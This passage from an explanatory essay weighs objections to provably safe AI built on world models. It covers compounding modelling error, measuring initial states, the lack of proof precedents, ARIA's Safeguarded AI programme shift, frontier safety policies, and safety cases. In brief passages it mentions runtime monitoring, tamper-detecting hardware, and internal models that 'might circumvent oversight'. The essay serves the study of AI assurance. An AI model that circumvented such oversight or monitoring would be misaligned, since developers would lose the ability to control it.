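For $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A system that acts once a second for a day would need an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 8.6 million to reach 99%. The value of $\varepsilon$ is also an empirical claim that has to be supported with data.

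Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to hold. The second is that an AI could be very dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This seems less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, in a form nobody can audit.

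### Missing data and missing precedents

Even a perfect model has to start from the current state of the world, and critics doubt that anyone could measure that state in enough detail. A map of about one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that exact physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that one cannot derive from physical laws. They propose to infer such facts from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

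A proof can cover a whole set of starting points, though, so the exact one need not be known. In the ARCH competition, all four tools proved that a car with cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds when the car in front brakes. The proofs hold for any initial gap from 79 to 100 metres, and an ordinary sensor can confirm that the gap is in this range. Like modelling error, uncertainty about the starting point can grow exponentially with time, so covering a set of starting points works best for short periods and well-instrumented machines and helps much less with cells, brains or economies.

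A third objection is that nobody has produced comparable proofs for existing technology. Drones, DNA synthesisers and self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. If such proofs were close to achievable, we would expect a few examples by now. Engineers do use formal methods for spacecraft software, but those proofs concern the code, so a lander with perfect code can still crash.

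Defenders can answer that the effort proofs require has been the obstacle and that AI is about to reduce it. They can also cite bridges as a precedent. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Theory did make bridges much safer, but engineers rely on calculations with safety margins, supported by inspections, and don't claim to have proved that a bridge will stand.

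The argument that AI can make theorem proving easier answers only part of the objection. Easier proving helps where the proof is the bottleneck, as in software. It doesn't provide measurements of human cells or a definition of harm, and experts have already worked on such problems for decades. AI may speed up that work too, but if this takes systems far more capable than people, we would get the guarantees only after building the systems they were meant to control.

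A given machine may also not match the design in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. For hardware, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. They also suggest monitoring a system while it runs and switching to the backup if observations contradict the world model.

On balance, the objections are strong against the proposal's most ambitious examples, which include a medical adviser with a model of the human body and a "climate agent" whose geoengineering plans verifiably stabilise the climate. They matter little for verified code translation or access control, where the relevant part of the world is mostly software.

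### ARIA's change of direction

The largest public test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple directed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis, Ammann writes that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI can be economically useful in business- and safety-critical settings. A central part of the programme was a single new organisation that would develop the machine learning for the whole workflow. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for it, and in the *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call*, ARIA planned for it to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

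ARIA cancelled this part before it began. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. Frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear without a dedicated team. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now aims to build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and to demonstrate their value in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser.

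ARIA says it made the change because general-purpose AI has advanced faster than expected, so the change isn't an admission that world models don't work. Still, the new focus on cybersecurity fits the critics' view of where proofs are practical.

### What frontier laboratories offer instead

The companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety policies rather than proofs that the models are safe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the models at an acceptable level. The policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

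OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a recent example, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its released models and, in some cases, from models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. It draws on general risk-management standards such as ISO 42001. A framework like this commits a company to a process, but the company can follow it faithfully and still release an unsafe model.

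A safety case requires more than a proved property. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and researchers are now debating how to write them for frontier AI. The argument can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement, so it doesn't require a formal definition of everything that matters.

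In a safety case for the ACAS Xu prototype, its developers might claim that the aircraft never come too close to each other. They would have to argue that the equations describe real aircraft well enough, that the networks and the equations together avoid collisions, and that the onboard program computes the same advisories as the networks. The early proofs about single outputs establish none of these three claims, and Bak and Tran refuted the second. For a large language model, developers would have to support nearly every such claim with tests and judgement, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence is enough.
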